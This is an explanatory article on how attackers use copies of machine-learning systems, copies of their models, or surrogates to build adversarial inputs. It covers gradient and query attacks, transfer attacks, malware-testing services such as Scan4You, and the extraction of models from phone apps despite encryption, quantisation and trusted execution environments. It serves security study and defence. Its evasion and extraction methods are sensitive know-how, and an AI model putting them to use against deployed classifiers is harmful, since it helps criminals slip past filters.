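# Copies of machine-learning systems and copies of their models: what each gives an attacker

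## The model, the system around it, and three kinds of copy

A machine-learning model is a function learned from data rather than written by a programmer. Training adjusts a large set of numbers, the weights, until the function gives good answers on a set of examples. The weights and the architecture (the plan for combining the numbers) make up the whole model. Companies use models to filter images, catch malware, recognise faces and sort email, but they seldom sell or serve a model on its own. Ordinary software prepares each input before the model receives it, and more software turns the model's output into a decision, such as blocking a message or opening a door. The deployed system is the model together with everything around it that affects the final decision.

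An attacker who wants to fool a deployed system can try attacks on a copy in private and use only the successful ones on the real product. How well this works depends on whether the attacker has a complete duplicate of the product, the model's weights alone, or a home-made imitation of the model.

### A photograph in a content filter

*A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) treats a machine-learning system as a data-processing pipeline, at the end of which the model's output goes to an encompassing system that acts on it. With x for the input and S(x) for the final decision, the pipeline is

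S(x) = g(f(t(x))).

The formula reads from the inside out. Pre-processing, t, is whatever the system does to the input before passing it to the model, f. Post-processing, g, is whatever the system does with the model's output before anyone sees or acts on it.

In this invented example, which uses ordinary processing stages, a website screens the photographs its users upload. A user uploads a picture 4,000 pixels wide and 3,000 high. The pre-processing decodes the file, crops it to the central 3,000 by 3,000 pixels, shrinks that square to 224 by 224, and rescales the colour values to lie between 0 and 1. The model therefore receives 150,528 numbers, three colour values for each of 50,176 pixels. Each of those pixels stands for about 179 pixels of the original square. The model never receives the left and right edges of the photograph, which make up a quarter of it.

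The model returns scores, say 0.81 for "violence" and 0.07 for "nudity", and the site uses them to decide what to do with the photograph. It blocks a photograph at 0.90 or above, sends anything from 0.70 up to 0.90 to a human moderator, and publishes the rest. It also checks each upload against a stored list of banned images, and it lowers the blocking threshold to 0.75 for accounts with recent violations. So the site sends the demonstration photograph to a moderator if an ordinary user uploads it, but blocks it if the account has recent violations, even though the model's scores are the same.

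An attacker could in principle corrupt the model or tamper with its output, but according to the *Tutorial*, most attacks change the input and leave the model as it is. An attacker can usefully practise these attacks on a copy. The attacker changes x to make S(x) wrong. Getting a wrong score from f is only a means to that, because the change to x must survive t, and g must still turn the wrong score into a wrong output.

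### What the attacker has a copy of

An exact system copy is a second system, S′, that gives the same final decision as the original on every input: S′(x) = S(x) for all x. Because the definition covers only decisions, someone could in theory build such a copy from different parts, but in practice an attacker gets one by obtaining the product itself.

An exact model copy has the same architecture and weights as f but does not include t or g. Its holder can compute the 0.81 in the example above but cannot tell from the model alone that 0.81 leads to review by a human moderator.

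A surrogate model imitates f without being identical to it. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) calls it a "substitute", or alternatively a "surrogate" or "auxiliary" model. *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attack techniques that the American non-profit MITRE keeps up to date, calls it a "proxy". An attacker can train a surrogate on similar data, use a ready-made model, or build one from the target's answers to queries, which is model extraction. A surrogate may be very good at the task and still get different inputs wrong from the target, so *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) separates an extracted model's accuracy from its fidelity, which is its agreement with the target on any input.

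### Whether the attacker can read it

White-box access is the ability to read a model's or system's internals and compute with them. Black-box access is the ability only to submit inputs and see outputs. The kind of access is separate from the kind of copy, so neither term indicates whether an attacker has the real model or system.

An attacker who buys a face-recognising door camera in a shop owns an exact system copy of every other camera of the same product and version, provided that the decisions do not depend on whose faces each owner has enrolled. Suppose the vendor has encrypted the software and runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that keeps code and data hidden even from the device's owner. The attacker then has only black-box access to this exact system copy, and can only hold faces up to the camera and watch whether the lock opens. With a surrogate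 trained at home, the attacker can inspect every weight, but the weights are not those of the camera's model.

| | White-box access | Black-box access |
|---|---|---|
| **Exact system copy** | An open-source spam filter, installed with the target's own settings and data | A shop-bought product that its owner can run but not read |
| **Exact model copy** | A weights file taken out of a phone app | A public interface to the same model that another company's product uses |
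| **Surrogate model** | A network that the attacker trained | A rival vendor's similar product, open to queries only |

The case in the middle cell on the right is more common than it may seem. Many products rely on the same few models, which their makers rent out through an inference API, a programming interface that takes inputs and returns the model's answers. MITRE notes that these products share the model's vulnerabilities, so an attacker can look for a weakness through the API and then target an application built on the same model.

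### How attackers find inputs that fool a model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gives a wrong answer. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces early instances to 1988 and to work on linear spam filters in 2004. The term comes from 2013 research on image recognition. In the classic case, a person looking at an altered picture of a stop sign notices no change, but the model reports a speed limit. The change need not be subtle or sophisticated, however. The NIST taxonomy describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, in which researchers went through 4,600 samples that the image classifier had marked uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked and blurred their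 images without using optimisation. The usual measure of such attempts is the attack success rate, the share of attempted inputs that produce the wrong answer the attacker wants.

The optimising methods rest on gradients. During training, a computer works out how the model's error, or loss, would change if each weight moved a little. This list of slopes is the gradient, and training moves the weights downhill along it. An attacker holds the weights still, takes the slopes with respect to the input instead, and moves the input uphill. In the simplest version, the Fast Gradient Sign Method,

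x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where J is the loss, θ the weights, y the correct answer and ε a small step. Every colour value of every pixel goes up or down by ε, whichever direction raises the loss. A linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results, shows why so little is enough. Let the content filter's model be linear, with weights of average size 0.001, and let ε be 0.01, a hundredth of the range from none of a colour to all of it. One altered value then moves the score by 0.00001 on average. There are 150,528 values, though, and they all push the same way, so together they move the score by about 1.5. Deep networks are not linear, and stronger methods repeat the step many times while keeping the total change within a limit. All of them need white-box access, because computing the gradient means computing with the weights.

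An attacker with black-box access can use a query attack, which involves submitting an input, looking at the answer, adjusting the input and submitting it again. If the target returns scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient from how they change between queries. If the target returns only a final label, the attacker can start with an input so heavily altered that the model already gets it wrong, then move it back towards the original for as long as the answer stays wrong. Vassilev and colleagues say recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to produce one successful input. MITRE rates such attacks as generally less effective than white-box ones, and adds that the vendor may be monitoring the interface that receives the queries.

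In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares an input on one model, usually a surrogate with white-box access, and uses it against another, so the attack needs no access to the target until the end. Attacks can transfer between separately trained networks even though their weights differ. The explanation Vassilev and colleagues report from several papers is that models trained for the same task learn decision boundaries, the surfaces at which the answer flips, that partly coincide. They also cite a finding that success depends on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the surrogate is. An exact model copy has the same decision boundaries as the original, so any input that fools the copied f also fools the original f, provided it arrives there in the same form.

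### What "exact" demands, and how a copy ages

Two models have the same weights only if the numbers are identical. Retraining a model on the same data with the same procedure does not reproduce its weights, because training involves random choices. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) measures how much difference that makes. It considers a seller who supplies a classifier to many buyers, one of whom probes their own copy for adversarial examples to use against another buyer's. For example, the attacker might alter a road sign until it fools their own self-driving car, then wait for the victim to drive past. The paper supposes that this search takes some 10,000 trials, which would make it impractical to probe the victim's car directly.

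If the seller ships identical copies, every adversarial example found on one works on all the others. Zhang and colleagues instead gave the buyers copies that differed only in the randomness of their training. On a data set of traffic signs, they tested a query attack called HopSkipJump, which uses only the model's final label, and the attack carried over to the other copy in 6.5% of cases. When they instead rewrote each copy's parameters to mislead the attacker's search in a different place in each, the figure fell to 0.5%. HopSkipJump shrinks the alteration until the input lies only just across the copy's decision boundary, where a slightly different boundary is enough to undo it. An attacker who plans for transfer can leave more margin, so 6.5% should not be taken as the general success rate of transfer attacks. Zhang and colleagues also say that independent training comes with no guarantee.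 Still, the experiment shows that a model trained separately on the same data can be much less useful to an attacker than an exact copy.

A system copy needs the same weights, code, settings and stored data as the original, which here includes the list of banned images. The code matters because two image libraries can shrink the same photograph to slightly different pixels. The settings matter because a copy of the content filter that blocks at 0.85 instead of 0.90 will block photographs scoring in between that the original allows. An attacker can often use a less exact copy. For example, an altered photograph that scores 0.10 is well below both limits. But to know which differences are harmless, the attacker must know something about the original.

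An exact copy may also stop being exact, because the decision depends on things that the formula S(x) leaves out. A fuller version would be S(x; v, d, h), where v is the product's version, d is the data on the vendor's servers and h is the user's history. All three can change. When the vendor retrains the model and ships an update, an exact copy of the old model becomes a surrogate, possibly an excellent one, and an attack built on it becomes a transfer attack. The data on the servers may never have been part of the copy. Two people who run the same version on the same day can still get different results because their histories differ, as happened to the two users who uploaded the demonstration photograph, so an attacker who tests from a clean account learns how the system treats clean accounts. If a product sends part of its work to the vendor, it stays an exact system copy only while connected,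 and the vendor can see the practice runs. A copy of a device that works offline and never receives updates avoids these problems and stays exact for as long as people use the original.

### The same things under other names

"Replica attack" is not a standard term for practising an attack on a copy, and the glossary of Vassilev and colleagues has no entry for it. The nearest published expression is Zhang and colleagues' "replication attack", in which a malicious buyer finds an input using their own copy of the model, then repeats the attack by presenting that input to the victim's copy. In MITRE's *Train Proxy via Replication*, "replication" instead means training an imitation of a private model on its answers.

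That technique is one of three under MITRE's *Create Proxy AI Model*, which corresponds to the surrogate model; the others are training a model from gathered data or architectures and obtaining a ready-made one. MITRE's *Full AI Model Access* combines an exact model copy with white-box access. It includes the architecture, the parameters and the "class ontology" (the set of categories the model can report), but not pre-processing or post-processing. MITRE divides black-box access into querying the model through its inference API and reaching it through a finished product or service. The shop-bought camera is one such product, though the entry treats a product mainly as a way to reach the model inside, not as something worth copying whole.

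Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by knowledge. White-box attackers have full knowledge of the machine-learning system, black-box attackers have minimal knowledge or none, and gray-box attackers fall in between. Someone with an exact copy of the model but no training data could count as either gray-box or white-box. The general definition of white-box knowledge includes the training data, and the taxonomy lists knowing the model and its parameters without that data as an example of gray-box knowledge. In its chapter on adversarial examples, however, a white-box attacker needs to know only the architecture and parameters. The classification also doesn't account for whether the attacker possesses the system. The owner of a sealed camera and a stranger who can reach the same software only over the internet both count as black-box attackers, although the owner can try as many inputs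 as they like without being observed.

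## What an attacker gains from holding a copy

An attacker who owns a sealed camera can practice on it without being able to read what is inside. Other gains depend on whether the attacker can read the copy and how exact it is, so an attacker with one kind of copy seldom gets all of them.

### Practice without limits or witnesses

The vendor of a live product may limit an attacker's attempts by charging for queries, capping their number, blocking an account after a few failures or watching for suspicious sequences of queries. On the attacker's own machine, a trial takes only time and electricity, and even a surrogate allows unlimited trials. *Model Extraction*, a page by the American research organisation RAND, describes stolen models as safe "training ranges" in which attackers can look for weaknesses before they attack the original. But an attacker can test the whole product only on an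 exact copy of the system.

Criminals have long paid for such practice. From 2009 to 2017, a service called Scan4You let customers test new malware against antivirus products and alter it until the products stopped detecting it. According to *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You*, by the security company Trend Micro, the service covered more than 35 antivirus engines and charged US$0.15 for one scan or US$30 a month for 100,000. The operators ran the products on virtual machines (computers simulated in software), so they were selling black-box access to near-exact system copies. The case shows a demand for system copies in general, because customers were testing whole antivirus products, whether or not a trained model made a given detection.

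Scan4You's selling point was its promise to send no reports to antivirus developers. VirusTotal, a legitimate website that also checks files for malware, shares information with security companies, and criminals generally avoid it. Scan4You's operators usually switched off the products' feedback to Trend Micro, one of the developers. However, the service also checked web addresses, and with Trend Micro's product this required queries to Trend Micro's servers. In the summer of 2012, the company noticed computers in Latvia checking whether it already blocked certain malicious addresses, minutes before criminals began to use them. It recorded these queries for years and passed information to the FBI, which arrested the two main suspects in 2017.

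An attacker can practise on a copy without the vendor seeing only if the copy runs entirely offline, as a model copy or a finished surrogate easily can. But building a surrogate by model extraction requires querying the target first, and the vendor can see those queries.

### Gradients

To compute gradients, an attacker needs white-box access to either a copy of the model or a surrogate. The owner of the sealed camera has the model inside the device but lacks this access, so they cannot compute gradients.

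Gradients save the attacker a great deal of searching. The content filter's model takes 150,528 numbers as input. An attacker who saw only its scores could measure the slope for each number by changing it slightly and running the model again, but each step would take 150,528 extra runs. Cleverer estimates need fewer runs. An attacker with the weights can get all the slopes from one backward calculation through the network, which takes about as much computation as a few runs. Some attacks combine gradients with trial and error. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) uses the gradient to pick promising changes, tries many of them and keeps the best. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), a study of Gmail's malware detection, found that trying more changes at each step helped only up to a point, because the gradient already picks out the crucial ones.

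An exact model copy gives the attacker the slopes of the target's own model, while a surrogate gives the slopes of a similar function. An attack built on a surrogate therefore depends on the two functions being similar at the inputs that matter for the attack. MITRE's *Black-Box Transfer* says only that if the surrogates are close enough to the target, an attack that works on them will "likely" work on it too.

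### Knowing the result in advance

Only an exact copy of the system lets an attacker know beforehand what the live product will decide. MITRE lists checking an attack in advance as a separate technique, *Verify Attack*, and says it lets the attacker choose when to strike, verify an attack once and use it on many devices that run the same model, and test an attack digitally before staging it in the physical world.

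MITRE's entry is about an offline copy of the model. Such a copy makes an attacker more confident that an attack will work, but the rest of the system may still stop it. *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*, a case study from MITRE's catalogue, describes a red team, a group that attacks a system in order to test it. The team had the target model and its data, and prepared adversarial examples offline, but still tested them on the production system before carrying out the attack. With a copy of the whole system, the team would not have needed that live test.

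### What the weights reveal about the training data

A model can also reveal information about its training data. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) describes two attacks that exploit this.

In membership inference, an attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a clinic trained a model only on patients with one disease, learning that someone's record was among them would reveal the diagnosis. The attacker looks for signs in the model's output, such as unusual confidence on an example from the training data. One method is to train "shadow models", surrogates whose training data the attacker knows, and use them to learn how outputs for training records differ from outputs for other records. The attack needs only the target's outputs, so black-box access is enough,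 and a copy mainly adds unlimited queries.

In attribute inference, which Grosse and colleagues also call property inference, the attacker tries to learn a sensitive characteristic of the training data, such as the share of patients who smoked. This requires the model's weights. The attacker can train many models on data with and without the characteristic, then train another model, called a meta-classifier, to tell the two groups apart by their weights. The attacker then runs the meta-classifier on the target's weights.

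For both attacks, an exact copy of the model is as useful as a copy of the whole system, unless the system stores private data outside the model. A surrogate trained on other data contains no information about the vendor's data. A surrogate built from the target's answers might contain some trace of it, but the attacker would usually learn more by querying the target directly. An exact copy remains useful after a product update, because the attacker can still learn the same things about the old data from the old weights.

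### A worked example

A copy can improve an attacker's chances of evading the product. In a hypothetical case, each input the attacker prepares has a 5% chance of evading the product, and the live product blocks the attacker after one failure. Without a copy, the attacker gets one attempt and succeeds 5% of the time.

With an exact system copy, the attacker can prepare 100 of these candidates and try them all offline. Each fails with probability 0.95. If they are independent, all 100 fail with probability 0.95^100, so

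P(at least one passes) = 1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 0.994.

The attacker then submits a candidate that passed, and it also passes the live system because the copy is exact. The chance of success has risen from 5% to about 99.4%, although the candidates are no better. At Scan4You's price for single scans, the 100 trials would have cost $15.

The calculation depends heavily on the candidates being independent. If they were variations on ten tricks, and all variations on a trick passed or failed together, the attacker would effectively have ten candidates and a chance of 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) quotes an exchange in which Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, says that engineering a tool to produce diverse attacks is the costly part for a criminal, rather than optimising any one attack.

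An exact copy of the model helps less. Suppose that 30% of the candidates that fool the model also get past the rest of the system. Among 100 candidates, the attacker will almost certainly find some that fool the model, and a single live attempt with one of these succeeds about 30% of the time. If a candidate must fool the model to evade the product, and 5% of all candidates evade it, then 0.05 / 0.30, or one candidate in six, fools the model. The attacker can therefore discard about 83 of the 100. About 5 of the remaining 17 would evade the product, but the attacker can't use the model copy to tell which.

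The 99.4% figure also depends on the product being unchanged since the test. If the vendor ships an update that the attacker doesn't have, the chance of success becomes 0.994 × r, where r is, of the inputs that passed the old version, the share that also pass the new one.

| Share of old successes that still pass (r) | Chance of success with the outdated system copy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 99.4% |
| 60% | 59.6% |
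| 30% | 29.8% |
| 5% | 5.0% |
| 0% | 0% |

At 30%, the outdated system copy is about as useful as a current model copy. At 5%, an input that passes the old version is no more likely than a guess to pass the new one. If the update closes exactly the gap that the attacker found, the copy is worse than useless, because it leads the attacker to choose inputs that are sure to fail. The attacker also doesn't know r. An attacker who obtains the update can test again and return to 99.4%, but that takes continual work. Scan4You's operators, for example, had to maintain about 40 antivirus programs. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) criticises earlier reviews of such attacks for ignoring how models change over time, and argues that changing models are especially impractical to attack.

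### Predicting the verdict and explaining it

An attacker with black-box access to a copy of the system can predict its verdict but can't see the reason for it. If the content filter in the example blocks a photograph, the shrinking may have removed the alteration, the model may have recognised the scene anyway, or the picture may have matched the list of banned images. The attacker would need a different remedy for each cause. Apruzzese and colleagues describe the same difficulty on Facebook, where a blocked spammer typically can't tell which layer of the defences was responsible and has to try many different evasions.

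An attacker with white-box access to a copy of the model can see which pixels matter and which way to change them, but can't tell what the whole system will decide. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore classify an attacker who knows everything about the model but nothing about the pre-processing as having limited knowledge of the system.

An attacker gains most from holding both copies. The attacker can use the model copy to prepare candidates that fool the model, then use the system copy to find out which of them also evade the product. In the example, 30% do. With 15 such candidates, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.70^15, or about 99.5%, so the attacker needs 15 trials on the system copy instead of the 100 needed before. White-box access to an exact system copy, as with the open-source spam filter, gives the same advantages and also lets the attacker see why the other 70% fail.

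### How often outsiders have access

Between April and July 2023, Grosse and colleagues recruited 271 people who worked with AI for an anonymous, unpaid survey, through social media, LinkedIn and professional Slack groups. Each participant described one project and reported whether third parties could reach its training data, submit inputs, obtain the model or see its outputs. Of the participants, 201 answered all 43 questions. Just over half (51.7%) had models in production.

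In 32.8% of cases, outsiders could only submit inputs and see the outputs. In another 25.1%, they had no access at all. Only 4.1% of participants reported both access to the model and the ability to submit inputs to it, which white-box evasion requires. Without the requirement of access to the model, the figure rose to 34.6%. These percentages are slightly low because their totals include participants who skipped questions.

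The survey also compared the number of queries that systems allow with the number that published black-box attacks need.

| Queries allowed | Share of participants | Published black-box evasion attacks needing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
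| No reply | 19.1% | – |

A limit of 100 queries would rule out nine of the eleven attacks. Against a system with such a limit, an offline copy would give the attacker unlimited trials. Where queries are already unlimited, a copy mainly adds secrecy. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research often overestimates what attackers have access to. They ask for more work on transfer attacks that succeed without knowledge of the model or its data, which they consider closest to practice.

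The sample leans towards Europe and North America and towards English speakers, and the researchers put its margin of error at about 6%. A more serious limit here is that participants reported only the access they knowingly gave. The 4.1% doesn't include weights that someone stole or extracted from a phone app, so it measures how rarely companies offer white-box access and is weak evidence of how many attackers have it. Grosse and colleagues warn that the real threat may be higher.

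### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers seldom need such access, because they choose the cheapest method that works, and simple tricks often work.

"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" first reports a search of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports in August 2022. The keyword "evasion" produced two results and "adversarial machine learning" six. The paper then describes the phishing study that the NIST taxonomy cites, which started from 9,174 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain in July 2022. Of the 100 possible adversarial examples selected from them, 25 had restyled company names, 23 had blurred logos and 20 had cropping. None of these tricks requires a gradient, and phishers have used similar ones against text-recognition software for decades.

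Apruzzese and colleagues say it is extremely difficult to tell from a finished page whether its maker used gradients or guessed, and that the only sure way would be to ask the attacker. In the slides for their 2023 conference talk, they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)." Another weakness is that the sample contains only pages the detector was uncertain about. If a page had fooled the detector completely, the detector would have confidently labelled it harmless and no analyst would have seen it, so the study couldn't find the most successful attacks of any kind. The evidence shows that crude methods are common and work to some degree, but it can't rule out sophisticated ones.

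A 2021 competition suggests that an attacker can use expertise in place of a copy. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that seven detectors passed them, without changing how the pages looked. They could submit as many pages as they liked, but fewer queries meant a better ranking. Four teams succeeded completely, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners, two scientists from Kaspersky, planned to build an imitation of the detectors until they saw how few queries a rival was using. They relied instead on their knowledge of web pages and finished on the last of the 42 days. The team with 9,982 queries probably automated its attempts and spent little human effort. Since a copy can be queried without penalty, it favours attackers of that sort, with less expertise and more patience.

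Newer papers take both sides of the argument. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) agrees with Apruzzese and colleagues on network intrusion detection, which looks for attacks in network traffic. It argues that real attackers can't see a deployed model's gradients, that outsiders can't normally query such systems, and that the measured features of traffic depend on one another too closely for an attacker to alter them freely. However, it relies on the earlier paper for how real attackers behave and adds no observations of its own.

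On the other side, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* considers an attacker who follows much the same procedure as GCG but picks the changes at random instead of by gradient. This attacker is also hypothetical, but the argument exposes a gap in the case against model copies. A random search still needs a model to score each change, and a copy does this privately and for free. A copied model may therefore be useful to real attackers even if they never compute gradients.

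The best recent evidence of what criminals want comes from police work. On 27 May 2025, American authorities, working with Finnish and Dutch police, seized four domains that offered services for hiding malware from antivirus products. One was AVCheck. According to the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE in *AVCheck website used as an anti-malware detection tool deactivated*, the Dutch police called it one of the most widely used services of its kind in the world. The sites tested malware against real antivirus tools, according to The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware*. Investigators made undercover purchases and found data connecting the services to known ransomware groups, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas in *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* (2025). Like Scan4You's customers,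 users of such a service can find out whether a product detects their malware without knowing anything about the product's weights.

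## Protecting models and products shipped to users' devices

Scan4You could sell private tests against antivirus products because anyone could buy those products. Any vendor whose product runs on customers' own hardware likewise has to supply attackers along with honest buyers, at the ordinary price or for nothing if the app is free. The vendor can still make the copy hard to read or leave part of the product out of it.

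Vendors still ship models in mobile apps because a model on the phone works without a network connection, responds fast enough for live video, keeps the user's data on the phone and saves the vendor the cost of running it on servers (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020, *Mind Your Weight(s)*). Many app developers license a model from a specialist such as Face++ or SenseTime instead of training one, so many apps can contain the same supplier's model. *SoK*, a survey of model theft from devices (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), mentions a model that more than 80 apps shared. An attacker who extracts such a model from the least protected app has an exact copy of the model used in all of them.

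Vendors encrypt, obfuscate or compile the model on a device, or run it in a trusted execution environment, to stop the device's owner from reading it. At best, these measures leave the owner with only black-box access, as with the sealed camera.

### Encrypting the model file

A phone app arrives as a package that anyone can unpack, and an unprotected model is simply one of the files inside. Encryption scrambles that file so that only software with the right key can use it. Apple and Samsung both offer it to developers, using the standard cipher AES. But ordinary software can't calculate with scrambled weights, so the app decrypts the model into memory before running it, and the phone's owner may be able to inspect that memory. The key has to reach the phone too, and Nayan and colleagues note that earlier researchers found keys in the same package as the model. Homomorphic encryption, a family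 of methods for calculating directly on scrambled numbers, would remove the need to decrypt the model, but the survey describes it as far too slow for real applications.

Ordinary encryption takes little time or energy. Nayan and colleagues encrypted a one-megabyte file on a Pixel 6 phone in 0.05 seconds and decrypted it in 0.02 seconds. In a separate test on a small image model, AES encryption used 3.28 joules, about a tenth as much energy as the other attacks and defences they measured.

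Many developers still do not encrypt their models. Sun and colleagues collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that contained models. To tell which models were encrypted, they measured each file's entropy, a score from 0 to 8 for how random its bytes look. Good encryption makes a file look almost perfectly random. By this test, 602 of the apps (41%) did not encrypt their models at all.

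The researchers then ran apps that did encrypt their models, searched memory for the decrypted versions, and recovered 18 distinct models. Because developers share models, these affected 347 apps, or 43% of all apps with protected models according to the paper's introduction. The abstract gives a success rate of 66%, apparently calculated from a different total, so 43% is the safer figure for protected apps in general. Some developers had encrypted their models several times, but this made no difference once the app had decrypted every layer. The recovered models included commercial products for recognising faces, reading bank cards and detecting malware. Sun and colleagues deliberately used simple methods and regard their results as a lower bound.

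Nayan and colleagues later repeated both halves of this work. They gathered about 210,000 app packages dating from 2020 onwards, which contained about 16,500 models, or 3,000 without duplicates. They could extract 48.81% of all the models, and 33.83% of the distinct ones, directly from the packages in usable form. The share rose over the four years they covered. Unprotected models were also shared more widely. Based on the rounded totals, each appeared in about eight packages on average, compared with about four for the rest. The researchers suspect that developers neglect encryption partly because most tools for it work only with one company's products or one machine-learning framework.

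Nayan and colleagues had much less success than Sun and colleagues in recovering encrypted models from memory. Sun and colleagues' tool recognised only two file formats, so it could handle only 27 of the distinct encrypted models. Nayan and colleagues picked ten of these at random and failed to get a complete, useful model from any. Some apps did not run under the analysis software, and others started their model only after the user had registered a phone number from a particular country or opened a local bank account.

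Ten models is a small sample, but the result shows that encryption forces an attacker to work on each model by hand, and that this work may fail. Without encryption, a script can collect models from thousands of apps. Encryption therefore protects an obscure app quite well, but a famous one much less, because an attacker may think it worth the effort, such as opening an account to attack a bank's app.

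### Obfuscating the model and its code

Obfuscation puts the model in a form that the processor can run but a person has trouble understanding. A developer can strip the names from the model's layers, as Tencent's NCNN framework does, or turn the whole model into C++ code, as the MACE framework does. The weights remain on the device, but the developer hides which numbers belong to which layer, what kind of input the model expects and what each output stands for.

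Obfuscation hinders an attacker who has a model file but not the surrounding system. The attacker must work out from the app's code how the app prepares its inputs, and whether output number seven means "bank card" or "passport". According to Nayan and colleagues, an attacker is most likely to succeed with a common kind of model built with a popular framework. Sun and colleagues, however, did not count obfuscation as protection, because a thief can run a model without understanding it. Their reasoning applies to a competitor who wants to reuse a face recogniser. An attacker who wants to fool one needs to understand somewhat more about it, though running a few inputs through the model will often reveal what its outputs mean.

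Stripping names adds no work when the app runs. Stronger schemes make the model useless outside its own app but add some work to each run. The MindSpore framework can scramble a model so that it returns nonsense unless the app has the scrambling scheme, and the research tool MMGuard adds an extra input that must receive a secret token for the model to work properly. In both cases, the legitimate app has to supply the secret whenever it uses the model, so an attacker who can watch the app running may get around these schemes much as they would get around encryption.

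### Compiling away the gradients

Developers compile models for phones mainly to make them smaller and faster. TensorFlow Lite, Google's widely used framework for this, can replace the usual 32-bit numbers with 8-bit whole numbers, which take up a quarter of the space. The process, called quantisation, follows the formula

Q = round(R/S + Z),

where R is the original value, S is the size of one step and Z is the whole number that stands for zero. In an example from Miao, Feng and colleagues, in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*, S is 0.405654 and Z is 131. A value of 2.365 becomes 136.83, which rounds to 137, and so does every other value between about 2.23 and 2.64.

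Quantisation hinders attackers who rely on gradients because it turns the model's smooth functions into step functions. A small change to the input has no effect until some value reaches the edge of its step, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the attacker no direction to follow. TensorFlow Lite also leaves out the functions that compute gradients. However, the file still contains the architecture and the rounded weights, and anyone who can open it can read them. Quantisation loses a little precision but saves the vendor memory and time.

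For some years, researchers treated compiled models as impossible to attack directly and used surrogates instead. Many developers start from a public model and retrain only part of it. In *Smart App Attack*, Huang and Chen (2022) exploited this by identifying the public model behind each app's model and training a surrogate from it. They succeeded against 38 of 53 apps (71.7%).

In *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024) asked whether attackers needed surrogates at all. They found 244 TensorFlow Lite models in apps from Google Play and tried to convert them back into a form that supports gradients. Existing tools converted 16 models (6.6%) and mostly failed on structures and operations that the ordinary framework did not support. The researchers built a tool that resolved these mismatches and converted 92.6% of the models. In most cases, the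 converted model's outputs differed from the original's by less than 0.001 on a normalised scale.

Attacks using the converted models succeeded 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% for earlier attacks using surrogates, and the alterations to the images were a hundred times smaller. The 10.23% does not contradict Huang and Chen's 71.7%, which is the share of apps they could attack, not the share of inputs that worked. Zhou and colleagues tested models rather than whole apps, but their result shows how much an attacker can gain by replacing a surrogate with a readable copy of the real model. Compilation had seemed to prevent this, but a better converter overcame it in nearly all of the 244 cases.

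### Running the model in a trusted execution environment

A phone with a trusted execution environment has, in effect, two computers on one chip. The "normal world" runs the operating system and apps. The "secure world" has its own memory, which software in the normal world can't read. A vendor can deliver an encrypted model, then decrypt and run it only in the secure world. The model must still be readable while it runs, but it is in memory that the phone's owner can't inspect by ordinary means.

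The hardware still leaks information about the computation. Researchers have inferred the architecture of models, and sometimes their weights, from timing, power use, electromagnetic radiation and patterns of memory access. In their survey, Nayan and colleagues doubt that such attacks are practical, because the attacker must run software beside the victim's and record a lot of data unnoticed. This objection is weaker when the attacker owns the device and nobody else is watching. More persuasively, they tried two published attacks of this kind on models from real apps and could not get either to work.

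The main drawbacks are limited memory and slower speed. The survey describes the slowdown as significant but doesn't quantify it, and notes that secure worlds usually have too little memory for large models. Some designs also can't use the phone's graphics processor, which does much of the arithmetic in machine learning.

Designers have responded by splitting the model. ShadowNet keeps some layers in the secure world and sends the linear ones, which consist of multiplications and additions, to the graphics processor with their weights disguised. In a simplified version, the secure world would double every weight in a linear layer before sending it out, which would double the result, and then halve the result when it came back. ShadowNet uses a secret transformation that is much harder to guess than doubling. However, data now passes between the two worlds, which gives an attacker something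 new to study.

Nayan and colleagues reproduced ShadowNet's published results on three standard image models, but only in an emulated secure world. Preparing a model took far more manual effort than they had expected, and they could not test ShadowNet on the models they had collected from apps.

Language models are even harder to fit within these limits. *PhishLang* (Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) compared several as phishing detectors, running them without a trusted execution environment. MobileBERT, a small model designed for phones, used 74 megabytes of memory and took 0.39 seconds to judge a web page. Llama 2, with seven billion weights, used 4,873 megabytes and took 34 seconds even with a graphics processor, and its accuracy was almost the same. A vendor who wanted to hide the larger model in a secure world would need plenty of protected memory and access to the graphics processor, both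 of which secure worlds on phones tend to lack.

### Chrome's phishing filter in 2016

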